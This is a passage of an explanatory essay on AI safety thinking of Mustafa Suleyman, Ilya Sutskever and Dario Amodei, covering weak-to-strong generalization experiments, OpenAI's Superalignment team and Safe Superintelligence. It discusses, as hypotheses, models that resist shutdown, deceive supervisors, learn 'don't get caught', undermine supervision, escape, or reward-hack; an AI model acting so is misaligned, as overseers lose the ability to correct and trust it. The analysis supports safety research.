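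### Humanist superintelligence and its limits

In November 2025 Suleyman announced that he would lead a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. Until then the company's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he told Fortune (2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treated the team as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race for AGI. The cap was commercial and had little to do with safety, but it was one of the few firm limits on Microsoft, and it is awkward that Suleyman, who wrote a book on containment, welcomed its end.

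In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised to put limits on Microsoft's version of superintelligence, which would be "carefully calibrated" (quoted in Allen, 2025, *Mustafa Suleyman Outlines Microsoft’s Vision for Human-Centered Superintelligence*). His shorter article for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), added that this superintelligence should specialize in particular domains instead of endlessly improving itself for whatever purpose it arrives at, and that it must always stay "unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

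Specialization is the most useful of these limits. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human but had almost no universal intelligence, so nobody had to worry that it would take over the world. A medical system as narrow as Deep Blue would be similarly easy to control.

But the best medical systems may not be that narrow. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for a group of doctors who worked without colleagues or reference books. Although the task was narrow, the system was a layer of software around general-purpose language models, and it did best with one of OpenAI's. Keeping a general system subordinate forever would also require solving the alignment problem, and the promise doesn't include a way to do that.

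In June 2026, Suleyman said AI would automate mundane tasks but wouldn't take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported this as a reversal of an earlier claim.

Suleyman has become more alarmed about AI that seems conscious. In September he said "AIs are not conscious" and warned that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He also spoke of a possible "silicon species" that could rival humans (Euronews, 2026, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*). TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reported his call for an "urgent public debate".

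*Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model ‘rights’* (Daws, 2026) summarizes Suleyman's charge that training Claude to view itself as a conscious entity risks alignment failure. This overstates what Anthropic teaches Claude, because the constitution it published in January 2026 treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Still, a model that thinks it might have interests could have a reason to protect them, and users who agree with it might take its side. Researchers could test whether such a model is more likely to protect itself by training two otherwise identical models, teaching only one that it may have interests, and comparing how often each resists a shutdown.

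### Bad aims and bad hands

Legg worries most about what DeepMind's 2025 paper calls misalignment, and Suleyman about what it calls misuse and structural risks. The disaster Legg fears could start with one system in one laboratory, even if nobody stole or copied it, while the one Suleyman fears could come from thousands of obedient systems controlled by the wrong people. Suleyman's September warning about a rival "species" brought him closer to Legg, since such a species would have aims of its own.

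Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) take both misalignment and misuse seriously, and argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause great harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but they consider good governance essential, a view close to Suleyman's.

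Legg's proposal partly avoids the problem, because he wants AI with the ethics of a very good person, who wouldn't help a terrorist design a virus. But good people sometimes refuse their employers too, and Suleyman wants AI that stays subordinate. Both men would presumably want a model to refuse the terrorist but accept a shutdown. It is harder to say what the model should do if an elected government orders it to help watch every citizen. Obeying could help create the surveillance state that Suleyman fears, but refusing would mean putting its own judgment above that of the people in charge.

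## Ilya Sutskever on AGI, consciousness and superintelligence

Sutskever expects very capable AI to be conscious, and in 2025 he suggested that this might help make it safe. Suleyman, by contrast, wants AI that never claims to have feelings. Since OpenAI's early days, Sutskever has thought that people will build machines much smarter than themselves, and that these machines won't automatically care about people. But he has changed his mind about how to build them and how much the public should see along the way.

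### Beings with their own goals

In the December 2015 post announcing OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and just as hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

The filmmaker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed Sutskever between 2016 and 2019 and used part of the footage in a documentary, which Piroddi reviewed and transcribed in *iHuman (2019)*. The Guardian released more of the footage in November 2023. Sutskever said AI would solve disease and poverty, but he also expected far more fake news, worse cyberattacks, automated weapons and perhaps "infinitely stable dictatorships". These are mostly dangers of misuse, but he was also sure that people would be able to create "completely autonomous beings with their own goals", and said it would be very important to align those goals with ours.

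Sutskever pointed out that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He thought AGI would treat people in much the same way by default, without hating them. He also thought that teams racing to build AGI would have less time to make it care about people, and that if they failed to do so, something like natural selection would favor systems that put their own survival first. He therefore wanted several countries to build AGI together.

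The highway analogy shows that a powerful being can do great harm without malice, but it doesn't show that AI will. Animals had no part in designing us, whereas developers choose what to train an AI system on and can test it before they release it. Sutskever would probably answer that "designing" is too strong a word. In a May 2023 talk in Palo Alto, quoted by VentureBeat, he compared training a neural network to alchemy and said that researchers build a process, which then builds the AI.

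### Why a digital brain should be possible

In a June 2025 speech to graduating students at the University of Toronto, Sutskever said that AI would one day "do all the things that we can do" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day*). He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things.

This is a good argument that AGI is possible. If everything we learn and do depends on what our brains compute, then a digital machine with enough speed and memory could in principle compute it too. The machine could do the same work whether or not it felt anything. The argument doesn't show how long AGI will take to build, or whether today's methods will be enough. Sutskever has pointed out that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make AGI harder to build.

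Around 2010, he had used a more specific version of this argument to decide what to work on. A neuron fires only about ten times in a tenth of a second. Yet a person can recognize an object in that time, so the brain must do it in roughly ten sequential steps. A ten-layer network also works in ten steps, so a big enough one should be able to recognize objects too. AlexNet, which had eight layers, soon supported this reasoning. But the argument is little help in predicting whether networks can do tasks that take people hours or years, such as writing a novel.

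The worry begins with a machine that learns much better than people do. Speaking to Patel in November 2025, Sutskever compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but doesn't know much yet. It could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that copies of it could learn every job at once and combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The result might be superintelligent in practice even if nobody used it to design a better AI. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case, though he found the speed hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move slowly.

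He also thinks such systems will be hard to predict. In a December 2024 talk in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, he said that the more a system reasons, the less predictable it becomes. He said deep learning had mostly copied the quick intuitions people have in a fraction of a second, which we can usually predict. By contrast, the best chess programs make moves that even the best human players don't expect.

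Chess also shows that unpredictability isn't dangerous by itself. I can't predict the program's next move, but I can predict that it will win, which is fine if I wanted it to win. The danger comes when a system has the wrong goal and its plans are too clever for anyone to check beforehand. In his first interview with Patel, in 2023, Sutskever warned against underestimating how hard it would be to align models that are smarter than us and can misrepresent their intentions.

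### "Slightly conscious"

On February 9, 2022, Sutskever wrote on Twitter, "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He gave no argument and didn't define "conscious".

The reaction to Sutskever's post was mostly hostile. LeCun's reply, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?*, began "Nope". He thought consciousness would need a particular kind of large-scale structure that no current network had. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, replied that a system must first show "deep understanding" of some subject. Other researchers cared more about the effect on the public. Last Week in AI complained in *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* that popular articles were already treating the post as evidence, and Futurism reported that some critics dismissed it as a "sales pitch" for OpenAI.

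Sutskever had a few defenders. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, replied "agree", according to *The Black Box Awakens*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI that listed the post among the year's AI "horror stories". Tamay Besiroglu, then a researcher at MIT, was disappointed that so many of his colleagues had mocked the idea. Downes, who writes about education and technology, argued that if consciousness is just experience, a network could have a very small amount of it, less than a worm has.

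None of these replies settles the matter. Pearl's condition seems too strict, since a newborn baby can feel pain without a deep understanding of anything. Downes makes the claim easier to defend by accepting that everything might be conscious to some degree, but that would also make the claim much less interesting. LeCun may be right about the missing structure, but researchers don't agree on which structures consciousness needs. The complaint about publicity is fair, because the chief scientist of an AI company should expect newspapers to repeat what he says, but it has no bearing on whether Sutskever was right.

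Sutskever returned to the subject in October 2023, when he told MIT Technology Review that a chatbot was a bit like a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain is an imaginary brain that forms by chance from drifting particles, exists for a moment and falls apart. He suggested that something might be there during a conversation that is gone when the conversation ends.

Altman has also credited Sutskever with an idea for testing whether a model is conscious. Researchers would train a model on text with every mention of consciousness removed, then describe inner experience to it. If the model replied that it knew exactly what they meant, that would be some evidence that it was conscious. This is better than asking an ordinary chatbot, which was trained on countless descriptions of feelings. But removing every hint from that much text would be very hard, and a model that failed the test might still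 be conscious.

### From scaling to research

The NeurIPS talk marked an award for a translation paper Sutskever had written with two colleagues ten years earlier. He showed a slide from his original presentation, where he had said that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was sure to succeed. OpenAI's language models later gave that claim a lot of support. As late as 2023, Patel titled one part of his interview with Sutskever "New ideas are overrated".

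In December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. He called data the fossil fuel of AI because computers keep improving but there is only one internet.

In November 2025 he divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thought a new age of research was starting, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

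Scaling laws help to explain why someone might think this. In 2020 OpenAI researchers, Amodei among them, found that a language model's error L fell with the computing power C used to train it roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

With 100 times as much computing, the error is multiplied by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, so it falls by only about a fifth. This doesn't prove Sutskever's point, because a fairly small fall in error can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

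Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He also described two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said that the second would probably have the better career and that current models are like the first.

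Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But our ancestors didn't write computer programs, and people still learn to do it from few examples. He took this as a sign that the brain has a better general method of learning, and that AI could have one too. He said he had ideas about what that method was but couldn't discuss them freely.

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and he went along with Patel's talk of companies stalling. This caused confusion, and he later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Rapid progress since then therefore doesn't refute him. But his claim is harder to test, because he hasn't said exactly what is missing or how we could tell if scaling supplied it.

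He also connects generalization to safety. A model trained on thousands of examples not to deceive patients might learn to be honest with everyone, or it might learn to be honest only with patients and go on to deceive their insurance company. Sutskever suggested that many alignment failures could be of this kind, in which case a better way of learning would make AI both more capable and easier to align. But a model that generalizes well could also learn the wrong lesson, such as "don't get caught", and apply it reliably. He said that nobody could yet answer these questions.

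### An AI that cares about sentient life

Sutskever used to talk about making AI that loves people. A University of Toronto article from his time at OpenAI mentions his hope of growing an AI that "loves humanity". In October 2023, he said the gold standard would be a machine that sees people the way parents see their children. Hinton made a similar proposal, about mothers and babies, almost two years later.

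In November 2025 Sutskever argued that AI companies had all focused on self-improving AI and should instead try to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient life means beings that can feel, which would include people, many animals and, he believes, the AI itself.

Sutskever thinks it may be easier to make AI care about all sentient life than about people alone. He suspects that we understand others with the same brain circuits we use to understand ourselves, because that is the most efficient way, and that our empathy for animals is a side effect. He mentioned mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. A sentient AI might likewise use its model of itself to understand other beings that feel, and come to care about them. An AI that cared only about humans would need a special rule for a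 species it didn't belong to.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Scientists still dispute how much mirror neurons have to do with empathy, and it is possible to understand someone's feelings without caring about that person. If empathy depends on similarity, an AI might care most about other AIs. Sutskever's own highway analogy is a good counterexample, since the people in it have some empathy for the animals and build the road anyway.

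Sutskever said that the AI "will be sentient". If LeCun's objection in the 2022 dispute also applies to future systems, the AI would have no feelings of its own to extend to others, and the proposal would lose its main advantage.

Patel raised a different problem, which is that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, and if they are sentient, people would be a tiny minority of the beings that count. Eight billion people among a trillion AIs would be less than 1% of the total. An AI that its developers had asked to care equally about every sentient being might reasonably give the land and electricity to the other 99%, and it would be doing exactly what they had asked. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) still listed how well so many AIs would treat people as an important disagreement between Patel's guests.

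Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best aim, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, because even a sensible goal could have results we wouldn't like if a very powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. He didn't know how to impose such a cap. A year later, on November 30, 2026, his former company OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which similarly calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

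If the first few very powerful systems cared about sentient life, Sutskever thought things could go well for quite some time. He was less comfortable about the long run. Everyone might have a personal AI that earns their money and argues for them in politics, but then people would just read its reports and stop taking part. His solution, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through a brain implant, so that they would understand whatever their AI understood. Anyone who refused the implant would face a difficult choice.

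### Letting people see it

Sutskever's views on openness have changed more than once. OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Weeks later, in an email to Musk that OpenAI released in 2024, he wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In March 2023 he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. After he left OpenAI, his new company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to build superintelligence without selling anything first.

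By November 2025 he was less sure about that plan. He still saw the appeal of avoiding the "rat race", in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find powerful AI so hard to imagine. He compared them to young people who discuss what it is like to be old and frail, then go back to a life in which it isn't true. He thought seeing an AI do something affects people much more than reading an essay about it. "The whole problem is the power," he said, and he thought even most AI researchers couldn't picture it.

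Patel offered another reason for gradual release, close to Ng's argument about learning from early airplane crashes. Sutskever replied that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it in stages. His own case for gradual release depends more on how people would react. He predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, fierce competitors would work together on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning in September 2026 fits the first prediction.

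But showing people a powerful technology can also make them want to build it. ChatGPT taught the public a lot about AI and also led Google to merge its two laboratories and speed up. Sutskever expects something similar to happen again. He told Patel that when one company finds a better way for AI to learn, its rivals will see that something new is possible and try to work out how it was done.

Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and could be about to unveil its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A release would let the public see what the system can do, but outside researchers might not learn how it works. Sutskever has been willing to keep such details secret since 2016.

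## Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence as answers to the danger

Sutskever has twice set up a group to make superintelligence safe. The first, a team inside OpenAI, published some of its research and lasted about ten months. The second, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is a company he co-founded in June 2024 that keeps its research secret.

### The problem and the plan

Training a chatbot from human feedback works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Raters would reward whatever looked good to them, and the model would learn to produce that.

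In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. They would lead a new team, Superalignment, which aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

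They didn't plan to align a superintelligence directly. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on huge amounts of computing power so that it could work out how to align its smarter successors. Getting there would take three kinds of work:

1. Training. AI would help people judge difficult work, as in DeepMind's amplified oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
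2. Validation. Automated tools would search for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in a model's inner workings.
3. Stress testing. The team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them, much as an airport tests its screeners by sending through fake bombs.

This plan is attractive because people would only have to check a system about as smart as they are. But if thousands of copies produced research faster than anyone could read it, people would again be approving work they hadn't understood. A company could also use the same copies to make its models more capable, and it would have commercial reasons to do so.

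OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### A small model teaches a large one

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023, with Sutskever and Leike among its twelve authors. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues tested how well a small AI model supervises a much larger one. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had been through pretraining only, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. For most tasks the experiment went like this:

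1. They trained a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labeled the other half, and some of its labels were wrong.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, is an estimate of what the large model can do.

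Their measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that the student closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the strong ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of the gap. Even a student that recovered the whole gap would get one question in ten wrong.

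The student, a large model, can do better than its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining and uses the labels mostly to identify the task. Similarly, a fluent French speaker given a list of sentences that a beginner had marked right or wrong would soon see that the marks were about grammar, and could then mark sentences more accurately than the beginner.

The table gives results for three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using data from OpenAI's own work on ChatGPT.

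| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
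| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

In the invented example, recovering 80% of the gap would take the student to 84%, and recovering 10% only to 63%. The 10% figure matters more for safety, because reward modeling is the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's training from human ratings will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless someone improves it.

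The chess method is a small version of the team's larger plan. The researchers had the smallest model teach a slightly bigger one, which taught a bigger one still, and so on, instead of having the smallest teach the largest directly. This worked well in chess, where models could teach slightly bigger models but not much bigger ones. It helped only slightly with the language tasks and not at all with reward modeling, so a chain of AI systems that each align the next can't be assumed to work.

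### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss was the team's most successful idea. In ordinary training, the student loses points whenever it disagrees with its supervisor, even if the supervisor is wrong. The new method also gives it credit for sticking to its own opinion:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

- f is the probability the student gives to the answer "yes".
- f_w is the probability the weak supervisor gives to it.
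- f̂ is the student's own opinion turned into a firm yes (1) or no (0). The cutoff is set so that half of the examples in each batch count as yes.
- CE, or cross-entropy, measures how far the student's probability is from a target.
- α is the weight on the student's own opinion. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is equivalent to training the student toward a weighted average of the two predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and a large student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.4. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student's prediction changes little.

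The method relies on the student being right when it disagrees with its supervisor. In these experiments it usually was, at least when it was much larger than the supervisor. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Using it on a model whose values were wrong would be risky, because it would reward the model for ignoring correction.

### Why people are not just another weak model

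Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, the large students were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' mistakes, and the larger the student, the fewer it copied. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman model trained on human ratings might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, including any errors.

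The second problem is that GPT-4 had read a lot of human text, which probably included questions much like those in the tests. The supervisor therefore only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down, but no one has written down superhuman knowledge. The researchers began to address this by using AlexNet, the 2012 network that Sutskever helped build, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

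I would add a third difference. None of these students was trying to mislead its supervisor, and a student that only knows more than its supervisor is easier to deal with than one that also tries to hide its real aims. Sutskever and Leike warned in a footnote to their announcement that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

OpenAI published the code so other researchers could try to improve on the results. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested several changes, and only one, a version of the confidence loss, showed possible signs of a consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzed the method's limits mathematically, checked the results in experiments, and found that the student's errors depend heavily on the supervisor's quality and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.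 Training the student for too long also makes it copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this too, and could tell when to stop training only by checking the student against the correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman task.

The 2025 paper also has the more hopeful result that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This could be very useful because people can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer. But someone would first have to show that the assumptions hold for the system, and it would not be a success if the system disagreed with people because it had different aims.

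This work made progress on a question that researchers had mostly approached through theory or toy problems. It is still far from a method anyone should trust with a superintelligence, as its researchers said.

### The attempt to remove Altman

By the time the paper appeared, Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

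Globes describes the dispute as ideological, with Sutskever wanting safer, slower development and Altman wanting a profitable company. But in October 2025 Sutskever testified, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for other directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked all of it with the other people involved. The two explanations are compatible, since a board can't oversee a dangerous technology if the chief executive misleads it. Still, it is too simple to say that Sutskever tried to remove Altman because a model was unsafe.

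OpenAI's structure was supposed to let a nonprofit board overrule commercial interests. The board used that power once, but its decision lasted less than a week because the company was worth very little without its staff. Many employees also held shares that were about to become very valuable.

Whatever Sutskever intended, the episode seems to have hurt the Superalignment team. According to Kahn's sources, after that November he had no access to its work and played no part in running it. He had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power.

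### The missing computing power

Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between, but they said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Five said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. One disagreed and said it had been there from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

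The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to tell whether the company broke it. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and one source said nobody told the team how to calculate that share. Spread evenly, it would be 5% a year, but OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end. So even if the team had received far less than 20% after ten months, OpenAI might technically have been on schedule.

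The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled, that amount would be less than 7% of the new total. So OpenAI's refusal of the team's requests, when the team was so far below the target, is better evidence of its priorities than its failure to provide the 20%. By disbanding the team, OpenAI also gave up the most obvious way to keep the promise later.

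Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models the company was building, with quick feedback. Such testing is a reasonable approach to current models, and it resembles Ng's argument about learning from early aircraft. But it doesn't replace research on systems that people can't evaluate, which the team was created to do.

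Former employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and it could take back their vested shares if they broke it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing it. The provision may help explain why all of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, and it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check a lab's promises about safety.

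Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar work. The mid-2027 deadline is now months away, and the team that set it disbanded more than two years ago.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It doesn't plan to sell chatbots along the way, which it says frees it from "product cycles" and insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

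This looks like a direct response to what happened at OpenAI. The Superalignment team had to compete for chips with products that earned money, and a company without products can't have that problem. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that having no products also made SSI's budget go further, because bigger companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers.

The website doesn't define "safe". When SSI launched, Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of moderating what users see. He said that, at the very least, a safe superintelligence shouldn't harm humanity on a large scale. His later idea of AI that cares about sentient life is more specific, but SSI hasn't said it is building such a system.

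Investors have funded this plan without seeing a product. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists rounds of $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and a reported $2 billion in March 2025. Alphabet and Nvidia were among the backers by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. PitchBook, a data company, puts the total raised at $7 billion, which is $4 billion more than those two rounds and doesn't include Nvidia's next investment.

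On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial" new investment in SSI and a long-term partnership. It didn't give the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and will now use Nvidia's newest ones. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

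What that research involves is still mostly rumor. Sutskever has said it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said its first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, then wrote that he had been given access to the most important model of the year, but didn't name it. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) linked the two statements and noted that SSI hadn't published any research in two years. Both men would profit from a successful launch, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. As far as news coverage shows, SSI had not released a model by early December.

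Globes reported speculation that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after its training ends, by changing its own weights as it reads. Today's chatbots can use a new document during a conversation, but their weights stay the same. Experts it quoted thought SSI might have done this without the usual loss of old knowledge and safety training. If true, this would be a major advance, but it would also make testing harder, because a model could change somewhat after passing its safety tests.

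### Does independence make a lab safer?

SSI's plan removes one danger that damaged the Superalignment team but leaves others in place. The company still has to repay investors eventually, and Hetzner (2024) pointed out at its launch that it hadn't explained how it would do this or pay its bills. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. SSI promises insulation only from "short-term" commercial pressures, and people who have invested billions of dollars can still lose patience after a few years.

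A lab that sells nothing could still cut corners to reach superintelligence before less careful rivals. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta in 2025, which is some evidence in its favor. Gross left for Meta soon afterward, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

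The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside SSI can tell whether safety is "ahead". SSI hasn't published a way of measuring this, a test that its models must pass, or a level of risk at which it would stop. OpenAI did publish its weak-to-strong experiments, so readers could see that the method did badly on reward modeling, and other researchers could find out which improvements held up. If SSI has a similar method with a similar weakness, only its own staff can find it, and Globes puts their number at just over 50.

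Sutskever accepted a higher standard when he co-wrote the Superalignment announcement, which required a solution to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. A secret solution can't meet that standard, however good it is. His comparison with nuclear safety has the same implication, because the public relies on inspectors to check that a reactor is safe rather than taking the power company's word for it.

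SSI's website outlines a reply. The company treats safety and capabilities as a single technical problem, so publishing work on one would reveal a lot about the other. Since Sutskever expects rivals to copy any big advance, publishing could speed up the race and help labs that care less about safety. The public also can't misuse a system that SSI hasn't released, and the staged release Sutskever has in mind would give outsiders some chance to examine it.

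I find this a convincing reason not to publish everything, but a much less convincing reason to let nobody in. An unreleased model can still escape or help build its successor, and developers may already have made the most important decisions about its aims before a staged release. SSI has also shown that it can give outsiders access to its research without publishing it. Nvidia says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. As an investor and supplier, Nvidia wanted to know whether the research would work, but SSI could give the same confidential access to independent experts to assess its safety.

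## Dario Amodei: from safety researcher to calling for a slower frontier

Unlike Sutskever's company, which sells nothing and keeps its safety research secret, Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells its models and publishes much of its research on them. Amodei, its chief executive, also writes long essays about how badly AI could go. He worked on AI safety for years before he ran a company, and his early approach was very practical.

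### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In June 2016, three months after Ng told a conference that he didn't want to join a committee on dangerous AI, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought that arguments about superintelligence were often too speculative to be useful. So they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI systems, and listed five problems that researchers could start on right away. Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

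- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** The robot finds a way to collect its reward without cleaning the office.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot can't ask people about every object it finds, so it has to learn from limited feedback to throw out candy wrappers and keep cellphones.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
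- **Distributional shift:** The robot learns habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects are harder to prevent than they look. Developers could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that it shouldn't damage. A more general idea is to penalize change itself:

reward = reward for the task − λ · d(s, s₀)

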